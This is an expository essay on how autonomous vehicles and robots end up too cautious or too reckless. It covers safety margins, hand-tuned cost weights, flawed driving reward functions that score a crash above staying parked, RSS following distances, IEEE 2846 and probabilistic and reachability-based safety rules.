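A robot with no safety margin may hit obstacles, so the usual remedy for over-caution is to apply the margin selectively. *Using Lidar Intensity for Robot Navigation* (2023) warns that a uniform margin can close the free space in narrow or crowded places and freeze the robot. Its method puts most of the margin on the side of each obstacle facing away from the robot's goal, which keeps narrow passages open. *TravExplorer* (2026) addresses a similar problem in three-dimensional maps, where a margin around every solid surface would also penalise the floor the robot needs to drive on. It adds a margin only around surfaces that the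 robot cannot cross.

A margin can also be gradual. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023) describes the version in the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of open-source robot software, where the cost decays exponentially with distance from an obstacle. The user sets how far the cost reaches and how steeply it falls. *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (2017) compares a steep curve (reach 0.55 metres, decay setting 5.0) with a gentle one (reach 1.75 metres, decay setting 2.58). Moving 20 centimetres further away cuts the cost by about 63% on the steep curve and 40% on the gentle one. The guide recommends a gentle curve because it keeps the robot midway between obstacles. However, a gentle curve also gives a narrow passage a high cost along its whole length, so a robot may take a longer route instead.

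### Passable or impassable

Early off-road robots sorted all terrain into passable and impassable, which works badly for bushes. A robot makes a long detour around a few thin shrubs if its map marks bushes as impassable, and ploughs through dense vegetation to save a couple of metres if it marks them as passable. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, describe the resulting behaviour as "either overly aggressive or conservative".

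Giving each kind of terrain its own cost solves this problem, but somebody has to choose the costs. Silver and colleagues worked on Crusher, an off-road vehicle built at Carnegie Mellon University. Over more than three years, engineers made 145 changes to the structure of the hand-written cost function for its onboard sensors and more than 300 changes to the function's parameters.

The Crusher trials were also a rare direct test of whether a hand-tuned cost function is too cautious. Over more than 150 kilometres, the team compared a hand-tuned function with functions learned from human driving. The best learned version drove about 5% faster and switched between forward and reverse about 23% less often, with no significant difference in the rate of safety stops. By that comparison, the hand-tuned function was slightly over-cautious. However, another learned version that was also faster had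 twice as many safety stops.

Crusher's other hand-set costs had made it a little timid, but those for satellite maps made it too bold. On two courses of about 6 kilometres, the vehicle took slightly shorter routes with the hand-costed map than with a learned one, but over worse ground. On the first course, the worst terrain it crossed had a cost of 264.5 with the hand-costed map and 23.6 with the learned map. These scores came from the onboard cost function, which was also hand-tuned, so they are not an independent measure of danger.

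### One weight for every road

A fixed weight penalizes a unit of intrusion equally everywhere, even though the danger varies from place to place. Suppose an intrusion weight of 5 suits an open road and 10 suits a blind bend. With 5, the car passes the van in both places, and with 10 it waits in both. An engineer who worries mainly about the bend will choose 10 and accept needless waiting on the open road. Adding a visibility term would let the planner treat the two places differently, but the engineer would then have another weight to set, and rain or a nearby school might require further terms.

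Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that designers write a reward function with particular scenarios in mind, and that it may produce bad behaviour in others. Knox and colleagues give the example of a penalty for changing lanes, which also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Reward terms can also make a car too cautious. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane, combined with the usual safety terms, can teach a car to follow slow vehicles indefinitely.

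### Raising the penalty after every incident

Over-caution might also build up over time. A near miss leads to a report, and the engineers raise the penalty. Needless waits are less likely to be reported, so most corrections increase the penalty. If the weight on intrusion starts at 5 and rises by 20% after each incident, the car still passes the van after the first increase, to 6, but starts waiting after the second, to 7.2.

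This is a plausible argument, but I know of no records that confirm it.

 

The published figures for Crusher give the number of changes but not whether they raised or lowered penalties. Silver and colleagues describe engineers revisiting the cost function after any wrong behaviour, which could include avoiding something harmless. Knox and colleagues found that eight published reward functions had all been adjusted by trial and error until the trained car behaved satisfactorily. This tuning was ad hoc, but it may have lowered penalties as well as raised them.

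### Rewards that score a crash above staying parked

The same work by Knox and colleagues provides the main evidence against blaming hand-set weights for caution in general. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, often with help from the original researchers. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for three simple trips: one where the car arrives, one where it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one where it never leaves its parking space.

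Almost anyone would rather leave the car parked than have it crash, but seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Excluding it, six of the remaining eight scored the crash higher.

The reward published with CARLA, a popular driving simulator, shows how hand-set weights can penalise collisions too lightly. It gives 1 point for every metre of progress but subtracts only 0.00002 for the maximum collision damage and 2 for leaving the lane. A car that crashes halfway along a 1-kilometre route earns about 501 points, and a parked car earns none. Another reward function, for driving round a roundabout, subtracts 10 points for a collision, but a car travelling at 5 metres per second earns that many in about a fifth of a second.

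The other two reward functions do rank the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would accept. Let q be the probability that the car crashes halfway and 1 − q the probability that it arrives. If G is the total reward for a trip, the expected reward for driving is

(1 − q) G(arrive) + q G(crash)

The indifference point is the value of q at which this equals G(stay), the reward for staying put. Solving for q gives

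q = (G(arrive) − G(stay)) / (G(arrive) − G(crash))

The numerator is what the car gains by arriving instead of staying put, and the denominator is what it loses by crashing instead of arriving. If crashing scores higher than staying put, q is above 1, and driving is the better choice however likely a crash is.

| Task | Arrive | Crash halfway | Stay put | Crash probability at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
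| Town driving in CARLA | 1,003 | 501 | 0 | none |
| Roundabout | 1,225 | 601.5 | −50 | none |
| Crossing a junction | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 | 16.5% |
| Driving through a crowd | −31.4 | about −2,342 | −120 | 3.8% |

The junction reward subtracts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, adds 1 for reaching the other side and subtracts 10 for a collision. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, so it scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1. Driving therefore scores better than waiting if the probability of a crash is below 1.8/10.9, or 16.5%, which is about one crossing in six.

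To compare these figures with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted them into distances per collision. At a crash probability of 16.5%, the car completes about five crossings of about 20 metres each and crashes halfway through the next, so it travels 0.11 kilometres per collision. The crowd-driving reward, the stricter of the two, gives 1.02 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues based their human crash rates on the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which covers police-reported crashes in the United States in 2014 and 2015. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had the highest crash rates, with roughly 75,000 kilometres per collision when sober. Knox and colleagues multiplied that risk by 37 to estimate a rate for drunk drivers of the same age, which gives roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision. Since American law lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving,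 they treat the two figures as very rough bounds on the risk that society accepts. They found that a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would be acceptable even under the crowd-driving reward.

The comparison isn't exact. Police never hear about many minor collisions, and crossing a junction is riskier per kilometre than driving along an ordinary road. The results also depend on the time limit, which is 60 seconds in the version of the junction task with blocked views. If a successful crossing still took 4 seconds in that version, waiting would score −3 and the indifference point would rise to 35%. But no reasonable adjustment would close a gap of three orders of magnitude.

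For the junction reward to match the sober teenagers, its collision penalty would have to be nearly 7 million instead of 10. But a car that is still learning crashes constantly, so if training starts with a penalty that large, the car may learn that the best policy is not to move. The same penalty can therefore be far too low for a competent driver and still high enough to stop a beginner from moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves, or starting with a policy that already drives fairly well.

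These results describe the behaviour that the reward functions favour, which may differ from how the trained cars drive. In all four examples in the table, arriving still scores much higher than crashing, so the rewards give a car a strong incentive to learn to avoid collisions. The reward functions also came from academic research, mostly in simulation. Knox and colleagues did not examine the cost functions of conventional planners, which may forbid collisions with a hard constraint instead of penalising them. Their results show that hand-set weights don't always lead to caution, but not that commercial vehicles have cost functions that encourage reckless driving.

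### Other checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks, including the trip ranking, the indifference point, and checks for redundant attributes and trial-and-error design. Another is for unsafe reward shaping, which means rewarding a way of driving instead of the result. At least 13 of the 19 publications included rewards for habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or keeping away from other vehicles. These habits are usually good, but a car can stick to them at the expense of the trip.

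Another check is for loopholes, such as a car that can keep collecting a reward for progress by driving in circles. A reward function can also omit an attribute that matters. Without a comfort term, for example, it does not penalize violent braking. The last check is whether researchers have described the task fully. Only one of the ten publications specified the reward function, time step, ending conditions and discount factor (how much less a later reward counts) thoroughly enough. Without those details, nobody else can calculate the indifference point.

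### Reward design since 2024

More recent reviews suggest that little has changed. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most reward functions add up their terms without prioritizing safety over comfort or progress. Others use hand-tuned weights, for which there are few guidelines. The simplest collision penalties are the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. None of the reward functions they reviewed adapted to the driving context. They add that these limitations also apply to the objective functions of conventional planners, which Knox and colleagues left out of their review.

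*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) still describes driving rewards as generally hand-crafted from expert intuition. Some researchers now use large language models to write them, but *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) points out that these rewards still combine every goal into a single number. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, notes that experiments compare only a few hand-written variants and that researchers seldom analyse how reward design affects traffic flow. There is therefore little evidence of how much delay a given penalty causes.

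Low collision penalties also still appear in recent work. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying put scored zero and nothing else counted, driving would have the higher expected reward until the chance of hitting a vehicle reached 71% (25/35). The full reward has other terms, and the method may also limit risk outside the reward, so this figure is weak evidence of how the car actually drives.

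Better terms can sometimes improve both safety and progress, whereas changing a single weight more often trades one for the other. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a more detailed risk term reduced the collision rate in dense simulated traffic from about 62% to 38.8%, and the car got further along its route than it did with the simpler rewards. It still crashed in more than a third of its trips, which is far too often for a public road.

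### The price of a collision

The decision to pass the van also has an indifference point. If a collision costs C and the slow pass has a crash probability of q, passing has an expected cost of 3 + qC and waiting costs 10, so the car passes when q is below 7/C. That limit is one crash in ten passes if C is 70, and one in ten million if C is 70 million. Whoever chooses C therefore decides how much crash risk is worth taking to save seven units of delay.

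Most cost functions make this decision indirectly, by putting a weight on a proxy such as intrusion. Suppose one unit of intrusion carries a crash risk of one in a billion on an open road and one in a thousand at a blind bend. A weight of 10 is then equivalent to a collision penalty of 10 billion on the open road and only 10,000 at the bend. The same weight could easily be too cautious on the open road and too reckless at the bend.

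Ranking the goals instead of weighting them doesn't avoid the problem. Abouelazm and colleagues discuss strict orderings, in which a less important goal counts only after the more important ones. If avoiding intrusion ranked above avoiding delay, the car would wait behind the van forever unless the engineer set a threshold below which intrusion didn't count. They prefer "rulebooks", which rank driving rules without thresholds or weights and can leave some pairs of rules unranked, but someone still has to decide which rule gives way when the van blocks the lane.

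Knox and colleagues suggest putting every term in money, so that the trade-offs are at least explicit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a ten-minute wait costs about $3.33, so avoiding it would justify a risk of death of at most about one in 3.5 million. People may reject that trade, especially if the risk falls on a cyclist who gains nothing from the shorter trip, but they can see what it involves, which they can't do with a bare weight of 10 on intrusion. Fixed weights often balance delay against risk poorly, and they can make a planner either too cautious or not cautious enough.

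## How much caution do formal safety rules add?

A hard safety rule can keep a car waiting behind a van even when the weights in the car's cost function are well chosen. How often that happens depends on what the rule assumes other road users might do. Engineers usually write such rules as a minimum distance, a limit on the probability of a collision, or a ban on entering any place another road user could physically reach in time.

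### The following distance in RSS

The best-known distance rules are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash as long as other people behave within stated limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, reject the stronger goal of absolute safety because a car would have to stay parked to meet it. On a busy motorway, a car can do nothing to guarantee that other cars won't hit it.

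The rule for following another car imagines a bad moment. The car ahead brakes suddenly, at up to b_max. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react and may be accelerating at up to a until then. After that it brakes at b_min or harder. If v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f the speed of the car ahead, then

- during the response time, the car behind covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ
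- it then needs (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min to stop
- the car ahead stops in v_f² / 2b_max.

The gap has to cover the difference:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The proof assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the car ahead is therefore slower from then on, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The proof then only has to show that some gap remains when both cars have stopped.

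Two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the one in front brakes at 8 m/s². The car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 1-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 21 metres before it starts braking and another 60.5 metres before it stops, while the car in front stops in 25 metres. The required gap is therefore 56.5 metres, a headway of 2.8 seconds.

| Change to the example | Gap (m) | Headway (s) |
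|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 2.8 |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² | 36.3 | 1.8 |
| Response time of 0.5 seconds | 40.4 | 2.0 |
| No acceleration before braking | 45.0 | 2.3 |
| Car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² | 61.5 | 3.1 |
| Car ahead stops instantly | 81.5 | 4.1 |

If the gap becomes too short, the car behind must start braking within its response time and continue until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the car in front, unless that car reverses or brakes harder than b_max. They also acknowledge that a very large b_max leads to "extremely defensive driving", and that an infinite one makes the car treat all the traffic ahead as stationary.

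Most of the caution comes from assuming that unlikely events happen together. The rules assume that the car behind is speeding up when the car ahead brakes hard, and that the car behind then brakes only half as hard. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which explains the starting values in an open-source RSS library, shows how much the assumed acceleration matters in town. At 50 km/h with a 2-second response time, assuming about 4 m/s² of acceleration doubles the required gap from 40 metres to about 80. German drivers customarily keep 25 metres. Intel considered counting only intended acceleration but decided against it, because the software would also have to know about unintended acceleration, such as rolling downhill.

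Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) made a change of that kind in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS). They replaced the maximum acceleration with the car's acceleration a moment earlier, added a small gap for standing traffic and tested both versions on 6,146 car-following scenarios recorded in Shanghai. The modified rule gave higher speeds and smaller gaps. Of the 223 scenarios in which the human driver had nearly crashed, RSS made at least 80% less severe. In most of those cases, the modified rule raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one of the two controllers tested. So at least some of the original distance added little safety, although these were replays in which the car ahead could not respond.

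The relevant rule for passing the van is the one for oncoming traffic. It requires a gap that covers both cars' stopping distances, assuming that each may accelerate during its response time before it brakes. Suppose the automated car passes the van at 5 metres per second while another car approaches at 50 km/h. Intel's starting values are response times of 1 second for the automated car and 2 seconds for the other driver, acceleration of 3.5 m/s² for both, and braking of 4 m/s² and 3 m/s² respectively. With these values, the oncoming car must be at least 123 metres away. That figure assumes that the other driver speeds up to 75 km/h before braking, even with a car in her lane. If the rule assumed that she kept to the 50 km/h limit, a restriction Intel suggests, the minimum would be 76 metres.

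### Fitting RSS to human drivers

Whether 56.5 metres is too much depends on the comparison. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* points out that new drivers learn to leave 2 to 3 seconds, which is 40 to 60 metres at this speed. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers in American recordings fell short of the three-second distance by about 10% on average, though that average includes both tailgaters and people who had plenty of room. Ahn and Kim's *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network* reports that most simulation studies found RSS safe but its distances longer than necessary. By contrast, *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, by Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, found that human drivers did not often violate the rules in the traffic data selected for the study. These results can all be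 true, since the same formula gives anything from 36 to 82 metres in the table above.

Researchers have therefore tried to take the parameters from recorded driving. Elli (2021) separated ordinary car-following from safety-critical events, defined as braking at 4 m/s² or harder, which made up 0.15% of cases. An optimiser then looked for parameters that brought the RSS distance as close as possible to the gaps people kept. As a cross-check, the distances fitted to ordinary car-following had to be at least as long as the gaps in the critical events, so that the formula would flag those events as dangerous. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) uses a similar cross-check on data from Los Angeles. After testing her first parameters on the complete data, Elli changed the response time from 1.92 seconds to 0.5. In the worked example, that change alone would cut the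 gap from 88 metres to 40.

A simpler method is to choose a braking value that produces an already accepted following distance. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) sets the car's own braking at 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance roughly matches the German rule of thumb, which is half the speedometer reading in metres. At 72 km/h the rule of thumb gives 36 metres, compared with 36.3 in the table. The formula then adds no caution beyond what German drivers are already supposed to show. But this only works if the car can brake at 6 m/s² whenever it has to.

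Recorded driving is a poor guide to emergencies because it contains so few. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) analysed an existing data set of nearly three hours of drone recordings of traffic on a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the lead vehicle was 2.0 m/s². If nobody ever braked harder, a gap of about 6 metres would be enough in the worked example. That assumption is unsafe at 72 km/h, because modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², according to Intel.

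The same recordings also show that a rule can be too cautious even when every number in it comes from real traffic. Vehicles passing in the opposite direction reached a sideways acceleration of up to 1.18 m/s², but only for an instant, and none drifted more than about 10 centimetres within its lane. A rule that applied this peak throughout a two-second response time would have to allow for a swerve of 2.4 metres, more than twenty times the largest drift in 2,832 cases. Intel's library avoids this by assuming a sideways acceleration of just 0.2 m/s². The value has to be low because a car 2 metres wide in a 3-metre lane has only half a metre on each side.

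### What IEEE 2846 asks for

IEEE, the engineering standards body, published a standard for such assumptions in 2022. IEEE 2846 lists the quantities a designer must bound in each of several common situations. When the car is following another vehicle, the quantity is how hard that vehicle can brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes the pedestrian's speed, how quickly they can change direction and how long they take to react. According to IEEE (2022), the bounds should cover what is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

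*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard sets a minimum and leaves the refinement to regulators or manufacturers. Because the standard does not fix the numbers, one company could assume that the vehicle in front brakes at 6 m/s² and keep a gap of 48 metres in the worked example, while another could assume 10 m/s² and keep 61.5 metres. Both would have followed the standard if they could justify their figures. In 2022 IEEE knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. A United Nations rule for automated lane keeping counted braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule allowed designers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s².

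IEEE has since added guidance on choosing and checking the values in a companion document, 3321-2024. According to IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* page, IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car can therefore comply with the standard and still stop because it wrongly detects a pedestrian.

### Dividing up a 1% risk

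A limit on collision probability seems to avoid worst cases, since it allows some risk. Much of that allowance can disappear in the arithmetic. Suppose a robot has to pass five people over 20 time steps, and its designer permits a 1% chance of hitting anybody. There are 100 possible collisions, one for each person at each step. The chance that at least one happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities:

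P(any collision) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀₀

The planner can therefore keep the total below 1% by holding each of the 100 below 0.01%, which lets it check every person at every step separately.

The safety margin for one check is

margin = σ × z(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the forecast error and z(p) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed error exceeds with probability p. For 1%, z is 2.33, and for 0.01% it is 3.72. If σ is 0.5 metres, dividing up the risk increases the margin from 1.16 metres to 1.86. A robot 0.6 metres wide that wants to pass between two people then needs 4.3 metres of space instead of 2.9, even before allowing for the width of their bodies.

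The sum is nearly exact if the 100 errors are independent. The true total would then be 0.995%, because two collisions would hardly ever occur in the same future. But someone who is half a metre to the left of her forecast position will probably still be to the left of it a fraction of a second later, so the planner may count one mistake 20 times. In the extreme case, each person's error is the same at all 20 steps. There are then only five separate ways to fail, so each could have a probability of 0.2%, and a margin of 1.44 metres would be enough. A robot that kept the 1.86-metre margin would run a total risk of 0.05%, a twentieth of what its designer allowed.

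One way to avoid the double counting is to simulate many complete futures and measure the share in which the robot hits anybody. This takes far more computation, because a 1% risk produces only ten collisions in a thousand simulated futures. Another way is to relax the limit for later steps, where forecasts in a crowd are least certain and the robot will have time to replan. Shen and colleagues describe a planner by Chiang and colleagues (2017) that does this.

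Even so, 1% is not a strict standard. A robot that actually took a new 1% risk every ten seconds would hit somebody about every 17 minutes. Replanning removes much of that risk, but the designer can't tell how much from the limit in the formula. The 0.01% is also less precise than it looks, because it depends on the far tail of the error distribution, and checking that tail would take tens of thousands of recorded forecasts.

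### Everything a pedestrian could do

The most cautious rule does without forecasts. A reachable set contains every state that a road user could be in after t seconds:

R(t) = {x(t) : x(0) = x₀, and u(s) ∈ U for all s up to t}

Here x₀ is the current position and velocity, u(s) is the person's action at time s, such as turning or speeding up, and U is the set of all actions the person can take. The planner may use a trajectory only if it keeps the car out of every position in R(t) at each time t. This protects against any behaviour in U, however odd.

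For a pedestrian who can turn on the spot, R(t) is a disc whose radius is her top speed multiplied by t. The studies that IEEE collected give a maximum of 1.8 metres per second for walking in a laboratory and 12.4 for running, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A car at 36 km/h, with a response time of 1 second and braking of 6 m/s², needs 2.7 seconds to stop. In that time the disc's radius grows to 4.8 metres at the walking speed and 33 metres at the running speed. If the car had to allow for the running speed, it would have to slow down for nearly every pedestrian on every pavement. Two cars also could not pass each other on an ordinary road, because each is physically able to swerve into the other.

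A more refined method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, lets the car react. It still assumes a hostile opponent, treating the encounter as a game in which the other road user tries to cause a crash and the car tries to prevent one, and it computes the situations from which the car could not be sure of escaping. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) proposes learning a smaller U from data, and gives an example close to that of the van, in which the road is blocked and the car has to move briefly into the oncoming lane. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to learn how much of the effort of avoiding a collision each party usually takes on, since worst-case assumptions typically make a vehicle overly conservative. RSS shrinks U by hand,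 limiting braking and acceleration to what its designers consider reasonable. Shrinking U always shortens the wait but makes the guarantee fail more often.

### Margins from measured errors

Conformal prediction sets the margin from observed prediction errors. An engineer runs the prediction module on n recorded cases that it has not seen and sorts its errors from smallest to largest. For an allowed failure rate of α, the margin is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and a failure rate of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error.

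If the next case comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones, there is at least a 90% chance that its error will be within the margin. The errors can follow any distribution. But the guarantee is an average over all situations, so the margin might hold 99% of the time on empty roads and 60% of the time at busy junctions. The guarantee also no longer holds if people start to behave differently, which they may well do once a new planner is driving among them.

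*BranchDrive* (September 2026) is a data set for predicting what would follow from each of twelve alternative actions in the same driving situation. The researchers wanted a margin large enough to cover the worst overestimate of the distance to other road users among all twelve, in about 95% of situations. The resulting margin of 7.5 metres was large enough in 84 of the 88 validation situations, but it made the planner reject every alternative in all 88 and keep to its default action. *BranchDrive* calls this margin "conservative but operationally vacuous" and claims no formal guarantee for it.

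*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) applied the margins to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, and found them too small. In 184 cases, the margin held for at least 90% of time steps but failed at some point in the episode. About 97% of the failures came while the car ahead was changing speed. The predictor assumed that this car would keep a constant speed, and when it braked at 4 m/s², the largest prediction errors were more than four times the margin. After seeing these results, the researchers added braking and acceleration to the predictor's assumptions, which shrank the errors enough for the margin to hold throughout all 120 episodes they inspected. A 90% guarantee for each step still allows many failures over a journey of several hundred steps, and a guarantee for the whole journey needs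 a larger margin, closer to the 7.5 metres.

### Will people exploit a car that always yields?

All these rules treat other people's behaviour as fixed. Adam Millard-Ball argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that pedestrians will behave differently around automated cars. He treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both lose badly if neither does. Pedestrians often wait for human drivers because a driver might be distracted or reckless. If everybody knows that automated cars always stop, people can step out whenever they like, and the cars will move slowly through busy streets.

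The reasoning fits in one line. Let T be the value of the time a pedestrian saves by crossing now, C the cost to her of being hit and p the probability that the car does not stop. Crossing pays if

(1 − p)T > pC, or p < T / (T + C)

A pedestrian who has no chance of being hit is always better off crossing. If being hit is a million times worse than waiting, a one-in-a-million chance of it is enough to make her wait. Charles Fox and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2018), which models a vehicle and a pedestrian approaching the same spot and repeatedly choosing whether to slow down. In their model, a vehicle that never accepts any risk of a collision loses every encounter, so it has to accept a small one. Regulators are unlikely to approve a car that occasionally and deliberately fails to stop.

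Observed behaviour only partly supports the argument. The diner who kept stepping in front of the cafeteria robot was exploiting it, but that was one encounter among hundreds. At Stanford, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and observed how people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle reacted to a car that seemed empty. Their *Ghost Driver* study (2016) involved 67 people, most of whom treated the car much as they would any other. Neither case is a fair test, because the prediction is about people who have met such cars every day and learned what they can get away with. The model also ignores the pedestrian's uncertainty about whether the car has seen her, which means that p is never zero from her point of view, and the fact that many people wait out of politeness or because the law requires it.

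The harm from exploiting an automated car's caution also depends on the kind of road. If a driver cuts into the middle of the 56.5-metre gap with a 4.5-metre car, 26 metres remain, and the automated car must fall back 30.5 metres to restore its distance. If this happens once a minute, its average speed drops by about 0.5 metres per second, or 2.5%. If it happens every ten seconds, the drop is about 15%, but the car keeps moving. A pedestrian who steps out stops the car completely, and ten more may follow. If exploitation becomes a serious problem, it will probably be at crossings in city centres rather than on motorways.

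### The case for a rule people can read

Publishing a safety rule makes it easier to exploit, but it also lets outsiders inspect the rule, which is the best argument for having one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a model open to such inspection. They estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show statistically that a car causes no more than one death in a billion hours, and that any change to the planning software would require repeating the test. With RSS, an investigator can check after a crash whether the car kept its distance and responded in time, and whether the car ahead braked harder than b_max. Regulators can debate the value of b_max beforehand, and can see that raising it from 8 to 10 m/s² adds 5 metres to the gap in the worked example.

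Defenders also argue that RSS need not make a car timid. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) stresses that RSS assumes a reasonable worst case, in which the car ahead brakes like a human driver, not a racing car. Mobileye goes further, claiming that RSS permits assertive manoeuvres that over-cautious AI planners would reject. That is possible if engineers trust the rule enough to relax the planner's own penalties, but simply adding it to an already cautious planner can only remove options. Mobileye has a commercial interest in the claim, and the fair test would be to run the same planner with and without RSS.

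No single set of parameters for the rule suits every road. *VLM-CASE* (2026) summarises several calibration studies in which parameters fitted to average drivers were too lax for bad conditions and too cautious for normal ones. If rain cuts the car's own braking in the worked example to 3 m/s² and that of the vehicle ahead to 6 m/s², the gap grows from 56.5 to 68 metres. A car that always kept 68 metres would leave more room than it needs on dry days. *SafeCast* (2025) instead infers the limits from the recent movements of nearby vehicles, partly to reduce over-caution. This makes the rule fit the traffic better, but a regulator can no longer look up the value of b_max, and a car that has been braking gently may still brake hard.

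Engineers can also turn the rule into a penalty. *Balancing Progress and Safety* uses a risk term whose clearances come partly from RSS, and the term reduced collisions in simulation without slowing the car. The penalty is greatest where a collision is unavoidable and shrinks as the gap approaches the recommended distance, so the car can accept a slightly short gap when other terms in the cost function favor it. But because those terms can outweigh the penalty, the proof that the car will never hit the one in front no longer holds.

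## What must people label before a hand-written cost can be computed?

A distance rule such as RSS and the clearance term in a cost function both require the position and speed of the car ahead. The perception network that supplies them usually learns to find vehicles from recordings in which people have drawn a box around every one, a task called annotation. These annotations and the detailed road maps that many automated cars carry are made long before the drive.

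### What each term reads

| Cost term | What the planner needs to know | What people label |
|---|---|---|
| Delay and comfort | The car's own motion and route | Almost nothing |
| Clearance and time to collision | Where other road users are and how they are moving | 3D boxes, linked from frame to frame into tracks |
| Lane keeping | Lane centres, lane edges and kerbs | A lane-level map, or lane markings in images |
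| Traffic rules | The colour of a signal, the lane it governs, who has right of way | Signal states, and links between signals, lanes and stop lines |
| Margins that vary by type | Whether an object is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a bollard | Object classes |

Most cost terms that hold the car back need many labels, while those that push it forward need hardly any. An object that the perception network never learned to detect therefore adds no cost, which makes the planner less cautious. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2019), from another Uber team, used a simple hand-written cost map as a baseline. The map assigned a cost of 0 to the road ahead, 255 to detected objects and 100 to everywhere else. The team's data had bounding boxes only for vehicles, so a pedestrian in the road would apparently have had a cost of 0, the same as empty tarmac.

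Doubtful labels have the opposite effect, because engineers who don't trust the edge of a box usually leave more room around it. Suppose the stopped van leaves a gap of 2.9 metres, the automated car is 1.9 metres wide, and the planner requires 0.4 metres of clearance on each side. The car needs 2.7 metres, so it passes. If each edge of the gap might be wrong by 0.2 metres, the car needs 3.1 metres to be sure of the same clearance, so it waits. Uncertainty about an object's class has a similar effect. A planner that cannot tell a bollard from a child has to leave as much room around the bollard as it would around a child.

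### Boxes by the hundred thousand

*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed count. It uses 465 recordings of German traffic from the FZI-AURA data set, each 20 seconds long. These 2.58 hours of driving contain 725,459 labelled 3D boxes, or 78 per second, even though annotators labelled only two frames per second. The median frame has 33 boxes and the busiest has 415. Assuming each box took ten seconds to draw, the job would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year, though tools that copy boxes from one frame to the next could shorten it.

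Other data sets cover more driving. The table converts frame counts into hours using each set's labelling rate.

| Data set | Labelled frames | Approximate driving time |
|---|---|---|
| FZI-AURA recordings | 18,600 | 2.6 hours |
| nuScenes | 40,157 | 5.6 hours |
| NAVSIM | over 100,000 | 14 hours |
| Data used by Zeng and colleagues | 1.4 million | 39 hours |

Even 39 hours of driving, at an average of 40 km/h, covers only about 1,600 kilometres, while the sober teenagers in the American crash statistics drove roughly 75,000 kilometres per collision. A collection of this size will probably contain no crashes and few other rare events.

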